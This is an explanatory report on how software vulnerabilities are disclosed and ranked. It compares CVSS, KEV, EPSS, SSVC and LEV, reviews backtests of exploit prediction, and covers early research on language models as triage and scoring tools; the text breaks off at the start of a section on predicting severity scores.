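# Language models for vulnerability triage and exploit prediction, and the balance between attackers and defenders

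## How vulnerabilities are disclosed, ranked and fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading data without permission or running commands on someone else's machine. Software makers and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, and in 2026 the number more than doubled. Few organisations can fix all the ones that affect them, but attackers use only a small share. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs and Roytman, 2019) put the share with detected attacks at 2 to 5 per cent. In the paper's data, about half of firms were falling behind on fixes.

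Security staff therefore have to decide which reports are real and which vulnerabilities to deal with first, a process they call triage. Statistical models have helped with this for some years, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now help too. Language models can also find unknown flaws and write code to exploit or fix them. These uses raise two questions. How well do the models predict which few vulnerabilities attackers will use? And do the tools help attackers or defenders more?

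### From discovery to attack

A researcher or an automated tool finds a flaw in, for example, an open-source library that phones and web browsers use to open image files. The finder checks that the flaw is real, usually with an input that triggers it. (Working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability is an exploit.) The finder then reports the flaw to the library's maintainers, who triage the report and write, test and release a fix. Operators, meaning whoever runs the software, then have to install the fix. Any of these steps can go wrong. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in this field, cites a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 per cent of which failed to remove the flaw completely.

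The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each disclosed vulnerability a unique number and a public entry, the CVE record. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the programme and describes the procedure in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. A numbering authority, which may be the software's maker, an open-source project or a research group, reserves a number and later publishes the record with a description and at least one public reference. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the record and adds severity scores and product data, though it no longer does this for every record. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the NVD reclassified 29,000 records in its backlog as "Not Scheduled". Ranking methods that rely on NVD data have less information about those vulnerabilities.

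The library's fix also protects no one until the phone maker builds it into an update and users install it. Willis (2025), head of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, called the delay before the fix reaches the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, the team began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it had found the flaw in, but not the details. The ordinary patch gap follows, and is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the systems that need it. In large companies, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite, a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines.

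An attack can come at any point in this sequence, or not at all. A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the maker knows of it or before a fix exists. Lbath and colleagues cite research that found such attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. For later attacks, analysts measure the time to exploit, but some count from disclosure and others from the release of the fix, so published figures may not be comparable.

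### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maker, waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the details. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which exposes the flaw to attackers, and telling only the maker, who may never act. If the maker does not respond, the finder can turn to an outside coordinator. In the United States, such coordination ran through VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, from 2020 until September 2026, when CISA replaced it with its own VINCE-NT, as French reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

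Project Zero adopted disclosure deadlines because its researchers thought that patches took too long. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that vendors had fixed 1,629 of the vulnerabilities it disclosed to them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Vendors could therefore nearly always meet the deadline, counting the grace period, but these figures don't show how many would have been as quick without one.

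From 2021, Google Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch was released before publishing details of the flaw, so that users had time to install the patch. Its *90+30 policy* gives the example of a maker who releases a patch on day 47, in which case the details come out on day 77. If a flaw was already under attack, the maker had 7 days to release a patch instead of 90.

The 90-day period rested on a largely unstated assumption, once a fair one, that nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year, or roughly 1.4 per cent over 90 days. In November 2026 two large finders of flaws, Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic, abandoned that assumption. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report whether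 or not a fix exists, and would shorten the period to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's period from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Both organisations argue that if one model can find a flaw, another model or an attacker probably will too. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery, but neither organisation publishes a figure to compare with the earlier 5.7 per cent.

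Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how long to withhold a flaw's details once a fix is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates "a false sense of secrecy", and Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait. Anthropic has shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30. They also treat severity differently. Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws because, Silvanovich argues, severity affects the harm to users but not whether an attacker will discover the flaw.

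The makers whom Project Zero consulted warned that shorter deadlines could give attackers details of flaws that have not yet been fixed. They also warned that staff might fix bugs with a deadline before worse bugs without one, and that a maker who sees no chance of meeting the date might stop trying. Project Zero phased in its change for these reasons. Anthropic, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally has a human researcher confirm each finding, includes a candidate patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before it sends a project many reports at once.

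### Severity, attacks, likelihood and action

An expert who studied each vulnerability in the system where it occurs would produce the best ranking. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a US government guide from CMS, notes that a large system may contain thousands of vulnerabilities. Few organisations have the staff to study that many, so most use shortcuts, of which four are common.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit and what an attacker gains. Users can then adjust the score for the current threat and their own environment. Where they do not, the worst case applies, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The NVD calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores from 9.0 up critical. A score of 9.8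 does not indicate how likely an attack is. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that base scores measure severity and should not be used alone to assess risk, but many organisations have used them that way.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild (in a real attack), and a clear remedy such as an update. CISA counts failed attempts, even against a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers. It does not count scanning, security research or public exploit code on its own. The catalogue covers only past attacks, and an exploited flaw may be missing because the evidence never reached CISA or because no remedy exists yet.

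The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, is a statistical model that estimates daily, for every published CVE record, the probability that attackers will exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days. Each score comes with a percentile, which is easy to confuse with the probability. In an example from GitHub (2024), a score of 90.534 per cent at the 95th percentile means a 90.534 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days, and a score higher than those of 95 per cent of other vulnerabilities. What counts as exploitation depends on whose networks are monitored. CERT/CC (2022), in a post by a member of the EPSS group who also co-wrote the rival method SSVC, pointed out that the model was then trained on alerts from the networks of certain security firms' customers, and that only about 10 per cent of CVE records had a detection rule that could trigger such an alert.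 FIRST has since revised the model several times, but the limitation still applies to any organisation whose network is unlike those that supply the data.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that gives the operator an action instead of a score. The operator answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and the answers lead to one of four outcomes: Track (repair in the normal cycle), Track* (the same, but watch it closely), Attend (repair sooner) or Act (repair as soon as possible). An EPSS score can inform one of the answers. Since June 2026, US federal agencies have worked under a similar directive, in which CISA (2026) ordered them to set priorities by whether the asset is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit and how much control the attacker would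 gain. Agencies have three days to repair a flaw with the worst combination of these factors, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

### How to judge a ranking

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 open vulnerabilities and attackers will exploit 250 of them in the coming period, a base rate of 2.5 per cent. The security team does not yet know which 250, so it needs a rule for selecting what to fix. Three measures describe how well a rule does. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects.

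| Rule | Selected | Exploited among them | Coverage | Efficiency | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5,500 | 200 | 80% | 3.6% | 55% |
| Narrow | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Random pick | 1,000 | about 25 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |

The broad and narrow rules protect the organisation equally well, and both miss 50 vulnerabilities that attackers will use, but the broad rule requires five and a half times the work. It is also not much better than chance. Its efficiency is 3.6 per cent, less than one and a half times the base rate of 2.5 per cent, which is the efficiency of picking vulnerabilities at random.

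The measures hang together in a simple formula:

efficiency = coverage × base rate ÷ effort

For the narrow rule, efficiency is 0.80 × 0.025 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20, or 20 per cent. If attackers exploited only 125 of the 10,000 vulnerabilities and the rule still caught 80 per cent of them with the same effort, its efficiency would fall to 10 per cent, although it would be no worse at distinguishing exploited vulnerabilities from the rest. An efficiency figure from a test in which half the samples are exploited vulnerabilities therefore means little for an organisation where only one in forty is exploited.

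Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading here because it ranks a rule that selects nothing above the narrow rule. Selecting nothing is right for 9,750 of the 10,000, or 97.5 per cent. The narrow rule makes 850 mistakes (800 needless repairs and 50 misses) and scores 91.5 per cent.

Methods that give probabilities also need to be checked for calibration, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 1,000 vulnerabilities a 10 per cent chance of being exploited, attackers should end up exploiting about 100 of them. If they exploit 20, the model's figure is five times too high. Its ranking may still be excellent, because dividing every probability by five would not change the order, or the coverage and efficiency of fixing the top 1,000. Conversely, a model that gave all 10,000 vulnerabilities in the example a 2.5 per cent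 chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

Calibration matters to a team that fixes every vulnerability scored above a threshold, such as 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold raises both coverage and effort. *EPSS*, by Empirical Security, the company that maintains the model, notes that the relationship between threshold and effort changed when version 4 was introduced with new data on attacks. A team that kept the same threshold could therefore have a different amount of work.

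### Finding, ranking and writing code

AI can find unknown flaws, rank known ones, and write code to fix or exploit a flaw. These are three separate jobs, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Finding vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, since a researcher can report a flaw and a criminal can use the same flaw in a zero-day attack. Writing exploits also helps both, because maintainers want proof that a flaw is real before they spend time on it, and a working exploit is very good proof. Lbath and colleagues class writing patches as primarily defensive, which seems right for the patch itself. But once a patch is public, attackers can see where the flaw was and target anyone who has not yet installed the fix. CISA gave this as a reason for its new directive, saying that AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw.

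Defenders get most of the benefit from a good ranking of which flaws to fix first. They have thousands to prioritise and can be harmed by any they leave open too long, while an attacker needs only one that works against the chosen target. Forecasts of what attackers will do are also less useful to the attackers, who know their own plans. However, attackers can read the public scores and might choose a flaw that defenders have put off fixing because its score is low, so in some cases a ranking could work against defenders.

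## Backtests of statistical exploit prediction

A backtest applies a prediction model to a date in the past, using only data from before that date, and compares the predictions with what happened next. Most evidence about exploit prediction comes from backtests of EPSS, which is free and covers nearly every published CVE record. EPSS does far better than ranking by severity in its developers' backtests, but independent researchers who tested it on newly published vulnerabilities found a smaller and less reliable advantage.

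### How EPSS produces a score

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the method, as it stood in version 3. The model used 1,477 features of each vulnerability. More than 1,000 of these recorded which vendor's product had the flaw. Others covered the type of flaw, phrases in its description such as "remote attacker", the components of its CVSS score, its age, the number of references in its CVE record, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published exploit code. Published exploit code was the group of features that influenced the scores most, and the number of references was the most influential single feature.

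Four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise) supplied the attack records used as labels to train the model. The records came from honeypots and from intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. A vulnerability counted as exploited on a given day if any sensor recorded an attempt, even one that failed or that hit a machine without the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 vulnerabilities, 6.4 per cent of those published.

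Jacobs and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees to predict the labels from the features. A decision tree sorts vulnerabilities by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exploit code is public, and assigns a number at the end of each branch. The first tree makes rough predictions, and each later tree corrects some of the remaining errors. Version 3 added up 65 rounds of these corrections. They also tried a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, but it did slightly worse.

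The model estimates the probability that at least one sensor will record an exploitation attempt in the next 30 days, a period chosen to fit monthly patching. Scores change daily as the features change, so a score can rise soon after someone publishes exploit code. But the relationship the model has learned between features and attacks stays fixed until the developers train a new version.

For the main backtest, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data up to 31 October 2022, scored all vulnerabilities as they stood on 1 December, and counted attacks over the following 30 days. The probabilities were well calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for exploited, 0 for not), was 0.016. Lower is better, and forecasting the base rate for every vulnerability would have scored about 0.04.

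### Five versions

The first version of EPSS, described in its developers' 2019 paper *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It predicted exploitation in the 12 months after disclosure, which was little help to a team deciding what to patch this month. The table draws on Jacobs and colleagues and on two posts by the developer Empirical Security, *Introducing EPSS v4* and *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

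| Version | First scores | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | Logistic regression with 16 features |
| 2 | 2022 | Gradient-boosted trees with 1,164 features; 30-day window |
| 3 | March 2023 | More sources of attack data; 1,477 features; better tuning |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack data from malware and from software on users' machines; web mentions; a substitute source where NVD data is missing |
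| 5 | June 2026 | Better ranking and calibration; better detection of dangerous exploit code |

New versions are partly maintenance. Empirical Security acknowledged that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over its two years of use.

### What a score of 0.633 means

Empirical Security reported that, on data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The company does not name the measure, but it is almost certainly the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used for version 3. Random guessing scores the base rate on that measure, and 2.5 per cent is a plausible base rate. On the best-known alternative, the area under the ROC curve, random guessing would score 0.5.

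The area is the average of the efficiencies measured at each exploited vulnerability, counting down from the top of the ranking. Suppose a model ranks five vulnerabilities and attackers exploit the ones in first and third place. Efficiency is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the score is 0.83. If attackers had exploited the ones in fourth and fifth place, the score would be the average of 1/4 and 2/5, or about 0.33. A score of 0.633 means an efficiency of about 63 per cent, averaged over all levels of coverage. A team that can fix only the top 1 per cent of the ranking may get a higher or lower efficiency.

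In the December 2022 backtest, version 1 scored 0.30, version 2 scored 0.43, version 3 scored 0.78 and the CVSS base score 0.05. Only scores from the same test are comparable, because the same quality of ranking gets a lower score when fewer vulnerabilities are exploited. Version 5 was tested on different attack data, so its lower score does not mean that it is worse than version 3.

Coverage, effort and efficiency are easier to interpret. When Empirical Security released EPSS version 4, it compared the model with a common rule of fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or above. It set the EPSS threshold so that both approaches had about the same coverage.

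| Rule | Coverage | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | 74.6% | 50.7% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | about the same | 6% | 47% |

Of roughly 239,000 vulnerabilities with a CVSS score, the CVSS rule selects about 121,000 and EPSS about 14,000. This is a large reduction, but the CVSS rule is a weak baseline because it finds only one and a half times as many exploited vulnerabilities as a random selection of the same size would.

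The company's figures for the base rate are not quite consistent. It said in 2025 that it recorded attacks on around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, which is 5 per cent of 239,000. But the percentages in the table imply a base rate of about 4 per cent, or fewer than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The most likely explanation is that some of the 12,000 had no CVSS score and so were left out of the comparison. For May 2026, a base rate of 2.5 per cent across 318,000 vulnerabilities gives about 8,000. Empirical Security's *Performance*, a page about its commercial models, has figures for January to May 2026 that imply a base rate of 2.4 per cent in one comparison and 3.4 per cent in another. The company may be using different sets of vulnerabilities or different attack data in each case. With the same coverage and effort, an efficiency of 47 per cent at a base rate of 4 per cent would fall to about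 29 per cent at a base rate of 2.5 per cent.

### Tests on newly published vulnerabilities

The developers' backtests rank all published vulnerabilities, including very old ones. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a finding that 66 per cent of exploits attack flaws at least five years old. Many of next month's attacks will therefore be on flaws that attackers already exploit, and these attacks are probably easier to predict than those on flaws published this month. A security team that is up to date with its patches mostly needs help with the newly published flaws.

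Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS version 4 on that harder problem. They took vulnerabilities published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores at 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5 per cent by EPSS and the top 5 per cent by CVSS. CISA added 40 of them to the KEV catalogue in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection included 16 of those 40, and the CVSS selection included 5. For vulnerabilities published in the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS selection included 3 of the 11 that CISA added, and the CVSS selection included 4.

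The early 2026 numbers are too small to show that EPSS has become worse. The CVSS results also depend heavily on how one breaks ties. In the 2025 test, the researchers filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list from a larger group of vulnerabilities that all scored 9.8, taking them in order of publication. Other ways of breaking the ties would have given CVSS between 3 and 9 of the 40, still well behind EPSS. For early 2026 the range was 1 to 5 of the 11, so a different tie-break could have reversed the order of the two methods.

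*Evaluating Vulnerability Prioritization Strategies Based on CVSS and EPSS* (Pinto, 2026) gave EPSS even less time by using the first score each vulnerability received. Of 31,779 vulnerabilities published in 2024, 156 were in the KEV catalogue by April 2026. Only 44 had a first EPSS score above 0.5 per cent, and 28 of those were in the catalogue, an efficiency of 64 per cent. But EPSS had no advantage over CVSS for wider coverage. An EPSS threshold of 0.05 per cent selected 3,740 vulnerabilities, including 62 of the 156 in the catalogue, while CVSS 9 or above selected 2,714, including 64 of the 156.

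Even the 64 per cent may overstate how well EPSS predicts exploitation. CISA had listed 40 of the 156 vulnerabilities in its KEV catalogue before they received a first score, and version 3 of EPSS, at least, used presence in the catalogue as a feature. Some of the correct predictions may therefore repeat what CISA had already announced. The comparison may also overstate the performance of CVSS, because Pinto used severity scores from April 2026, which may have changed since the vulnerabilities were published.

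Tests against the KEV catalogue use a much narrower definition of exploitation than EPSS's developers do. When Jacobs and colleagues applied the rule "fix everything in the KEV catalogue" to their own data for December 2022, it covered only 5.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities that their sensors recorded under attack. Its efficiency was 53 per cent, meaning that the sensors recorded no attempt that month against almost half of the catalogue. EPSS can therefore do very well on sensor data and only moderately on KEV listings. Which result matters more depends on whether an organisation is worried about any attempted attack or about the confirmed ones that CISA thinks agencies must act on.

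### Whether the scores rise in time

A score meant to predict exploitation is of little use if it rises only after attacks begin. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) checked the EPSS scores of all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the KEV catalogue, using the score at the start of each month before CISA listed the vulnerability. Only 19.9 per cent had ever reached 0.5 before they were listed, and 22.4 per cent had no earlier score. The researchers concluded that EPSS often fails to flag exploited vulnerabilities in advance.

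This finding is weaker than it looks. A threshold of 0.5 is very strict when the base rate is a few per cent. In the version 3 backtest, a threshold of 0.088 was enough to cover 82 per cent of exploited vulnerabilities. Monthly snapshots also miss any rise in a score within the month. The catalogue already had 866 entries at the end of 2022, before version 3 existed, so about 70 per cent of the cases were tests of version 1 or 2.

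Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, studied a more recent sample of 22 of the 122 vulnerabilities that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in EPSS score was 121 times larger after the listing than before, and all 22 scores jumped two days after it. The sample is small, and Netzer works for Nucleus, which sells a competing product. The listing itself may also have caused the jump, if EPSS version 4 still used it as a feature. That would explain the jump's timing, but not why the scores had moved so little beforehand.

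Gordeychik (2026), in *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, measured how much warning EPSS gave for 308 vulnerabilities that reached the "urgent patch" stage of Gordeychik's own ranking system in 2025. With the alarm threshold set at 0.30, EPSS gave early warning of 19 per cent of them, with a median lead of 21 days. Only 12 per cent of the alarms were correct, or about 59 early warnings against 440 false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been real attacks missing from the public evidence.

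EPSS sometimes gives useful warning. Martinuz and Ceravolo report that the score for CVE-2025-68613 rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. But often there is no time for a warning. Of the vulnerabilities in their 2025 group, 70 were in CISA's catalogue within a week of publication and 92 within 30 days, while only 40 more were added in the next 180 days. A team therefore has to act on news of an attack for most of the flaws that CISA lists, and prediction is useful for the rest. The EPSS group similarly advises that reliable evidence of exploitation should override the score.

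### Whose attacks and whose systems

EPSS can learn only from the attacks that its partners' sensors record, and most vulnerabilities had no detection rule when CERT/CC raised the problem in 2022. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that network sensors miss attacks needing physical or local access, and that the data includes an unknown amount of harmless testing by researchers. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) adds that these limits delay detection and bias the scores towards vulnerabilities that sensors commonly detect. If a spy agency uses a flaw against only a few targets, the attacks may not appear in the data.

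The developers reply that the sensors give a fair picture of mass exploitation, which is what most organisations face, and version 4 added detections on users' own machines. This defence is reasonable for an ordinary office network but much less so for a power station. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) scored the vulnerabilities in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian grid network that attackers hit in 2015, and found very low EPSS scores for the equipment in substations. Criminals find such equipment hard to make money from, so the scores may be correct as forecasts of mass exploitation, but the 2015 attackers were not after money.

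EPSS estimates the chance of an exploitation attempt against anyone whose network the sensors cover. People also misread this probability as the risk to their own organisation. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision*, for example, describes EPSS as showing "how likely it is to actually happen to you soon". Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, summarising a 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, notes that a vulnerability exploited somewhere is usually not exploited everywhere.

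Combining scores widens the gap between the chance of exploitation somewhere and the risk to a particular server. Jacobs and colleagues suggest using standard probability to calculate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of a server's vulnerabilities. With 50 independent vulnerabilities at 1 per cent each, the result is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. That is the chance that someone, somewhere, will face an attack on at least one of the 50, but the risk to a server that is not connected to the internet may be close to zero. No public score could include this, because it depends on facts that only the operator has and must add, for example through the questions in SSVC.

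Empirical Security also has a conflict of interest. Its *EPSS Models* confirms that the company produces the scores that FIRST publishes. The company also reports how well those scores perform, using attack data that outsiders cannot inspect, and sells more frequent updates and its own models. For version 5, it gave a result for a single day, with no margin of error. But FIRST keeps a public archive of daily scores, so anyone with a record of attacks can run a backtest, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did. Their 2025 result supports the claim that EPSS beats CVSS, though no outsider has confirmed the size of the advantage that the company reports.

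### Estimating past exploitation

EPSS predicts whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, but a team may also want to know whether they already have. KEV lists include only known cases. Mell and Spring, writing for the US standards agency NIST, proposed a method called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses old EPSS scores to estimate past exploitation of other vulnerabilities.

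Divide the time since a vulnerability's first EPSS score into 30-day windows, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the scores on the first day of each. The chance of no attack in a window is 1 − p. Multiplying these gives the chance of no attack in any window, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁w₁)(1 − p₂w₂) … (1 − pₙwₙ)

The weight w is 1 for a full window. If the last window is incomplete, its weight is the share of the 30 days that has passed. Suppose a vulnerability had scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 in three full windows, and 0.10 in a fourth that is half over. Then LEV is 1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95), or 0.35. In a real example from Mell and Spring, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in had no EPSS score above 0.16 in any window, but its LEV after 20 windows was 0.70.

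LEV is meant to correct two problems. KEV lists are incomplete, and a high LEV can point to vulnerabilities that belong on them. According to Mell and Spring, EPSS scores are also too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, because the model does not take past exploitation as an input. (The model does leave out sensor records of past exploitation, but version 3 used KEV membership.) Mell and Spring suggest giving each vulnerability the highest of three numbers: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a KEV list.

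Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, but it can be far too high. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities have identical features, and attackers exploit the same 5 every month and never exploit the other 95. A perfectly calibrated model would give each a score of 0.05 every month. After two years, the formula would give each a LEV of 0.71, implying that attackers had exploited about 71 of the 100 rather than 5. The error arises because a vulnerability that nobody has attacked for a year is less likely to be attacked in the next month than its score suggests.

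Mell and Spring say that the margin of error is unknown, and they list a mistaken assumption of independence as one possible source of error. Their totals suggest that the error is large for older vulnerabilities. Applied to all CVE records, LEV gave a total of 39,925 vulnerabilities exploited by January 2025, about twice the roughly 19,000 that Empirical Security reports in its training data. Mell and Spring trust the older scores less, and they estimated that 1,006 of the 66,125 vulnerabilities published since version 3 began had been exploited. LEV also misses many known cases, since even a list of every vulnerability with a LEV above 0.1 would contain less than 60 per cent of the KEV catalogue. It is best used to suggest which vulnerabilities to investigate.

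### Disagreement among scoring systems

Organisations often have several conflicting scores for the same vulnerability. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an "Exploitability Index" on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. This index is a neural-network score from academic research, not Microsoft's index of the same name, although Hellsten and colleagues later described it as Microsoft's. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems.

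The kappa values somewhat exaggerate the conflict. The researchers divided each scale into equal bands, four for comparisons with SSVC and ten for the rest. Almost all EPSS scores fall in the lowest band because most vulnerabilities are unlikely to be exploited, while CVSS scores cluster towards the top. Two systems could therefore rank vulnerabilities in exactly the same order and still have a kappa near zero. But the rank correlations, which do not depend on bands, were mostly weak too.

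Someone who fixed only the vulnerabilities in the top three occupied EPSS bands would have fixed 4 of the 600, compared with more than half for the top three CVSS bands. Of the 13 vulnerabilities in the group that were in the KEV catalogue, CVSS rated 12 at 7 or above, while EPSS gave nine a score below 0.1 and had no score for three. CVSS therefore caught nearly all the exploited vulnerabilities, but it also flagged a large share of the others.

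Much of this disagreement is expected because severity and likelihood of exploitation are different things. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores for this reason, but selecting vulnerabilities that pass a threshold on either score can work well. In Pinto's data, 2,714 vulnerabilities had a CVSS score of 9 or above, including 64 of the 156 in the KEV catalogue. Adding those with an EPSS score above 0.5 per cent brought in only 25 more, 20 of which were in the catalogue. Some of the 20 may have been there before EPSS scored them, in which case checking the catalogue would have found them too.

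### If AI changes which flaws attackers use

A backtest shows how well a model would have predicted past attacks. Its results apply to future attacks only to the extent that attackers keep choosing flaws for similar reasons. Version 3's performance declined only slightly over two years, which suggests that attackers' habits used to change slowly.

AI could speed up changes in the patterns that exploit prediction relies on. Published exploit code was the strongest group of features in version 3 of EPSS, presumably because many attackers relied on code that others had written. If attackers can have a language model write an exploit from a patch or a description, the absence of public code will be weaker evidence that a flaw is unlikely to be exploited. Public code may also become a weaker sign of attack if researchers use AI to publish far more exploits than attackers use. Jacobs and colleagues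 raised the possibility in 2023 that attackers might deliberately choose flaws with low EPSS scores because defenders leave them unpatched. They knew of no evidence that this was happening, but it would be easier if exploits took less work to write.

Empirical Security (2026) says it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", meaning the surge of newly found flaws expected from Anthropic's Mythos model. Version 5's result for May 2026 is some evidence that prediction still worked once attackers had access to capable AI. However, if most recorded attacks are still on old flaws, a model could keep a high overall score while becoming much worse at predicting attacks on new ones. Repeating Martinuz and Ceravolo's test every quarter would reveal such a decline, though with 11 cases in a quarter, it could take a year or more to distinguish the decline from chance. The developers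 can retrain the model, but only after the sensors have recorded enough of the new attacks.

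## Benchmark tests of language models as scorers and predictors

EPSS predicts attacks from a table of features that its developers chose. Language models can read a vulnerability's description, a bug report or the code itself, so they could help with triage by rating a flaw's severity, choosing what to do about it, and predicting whether attackers will use it. To test this, researchers give a model a set of vulnerabilities and compare its answers with reference answers. The models reproduce published severity scores fairly well, but they have been poor at choosing actions and much worse than EPSS at predicting attacks. Most of these tests used models that are now well out of date.

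Demand for automatic scoring has grown because the NVD no longer scores every vulnerability. NIST (2026), which runs the database, reports that submissions of CVE records rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added severity scores and product data to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a presidential order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). The NVD still lists other vulnerabilities, but NIST has not scheduled them to receive scores or product data, though users can request these by email. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number has supplied one. A vulnerability outside the priority groups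 may therefore have no severity score, or only one from the software's maker.

### Three ways to use a language model

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies and identifies three main approaches. The simplest is prompting alone. The user describes the task and pastes in the vulnerability's description, and the model answers from its general training. This requires no labelled data, so a team can start on the day a new scoring standard comes out.

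Fine-tuning adapts a model to the task by training it further on vulnerabilities with known answers. It works well even with small, cheap models such as the BERT family, which are older language models that classify text but do not write it. But it usually needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and developers have to repeat it when the standard changes.

With retrieval, a program searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025), for example, converted each vulnerability's description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each new vulnerability, the program found the 24 most similar past ones and put them in the prompt with their correct labels. Some systems also divide the work among several agents, so that one call to a model gathers evidence, another proposes a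 score and another checks it. An analyst can inspect the intermediate results, but Ullah and colleagues point out that each added component can fail.

*A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (Høst, Lison and Moonen, 2025) compares two ways of guiding a model. Its system, TRIAGE, predicts which techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, someone could use with a given vulnerability. Despite its name, it does not rank vulnerabilities. One part asks the model questions from a written set of rules and looks up the techniques that match its answers. The other shows the model example vulnerabilities labelled with the correct techniques. The examples worked better than any of the rules did separately, but combining the two parts found more of the techniques that attackers use to exploit a vulnerability.

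### Predicting severity scores

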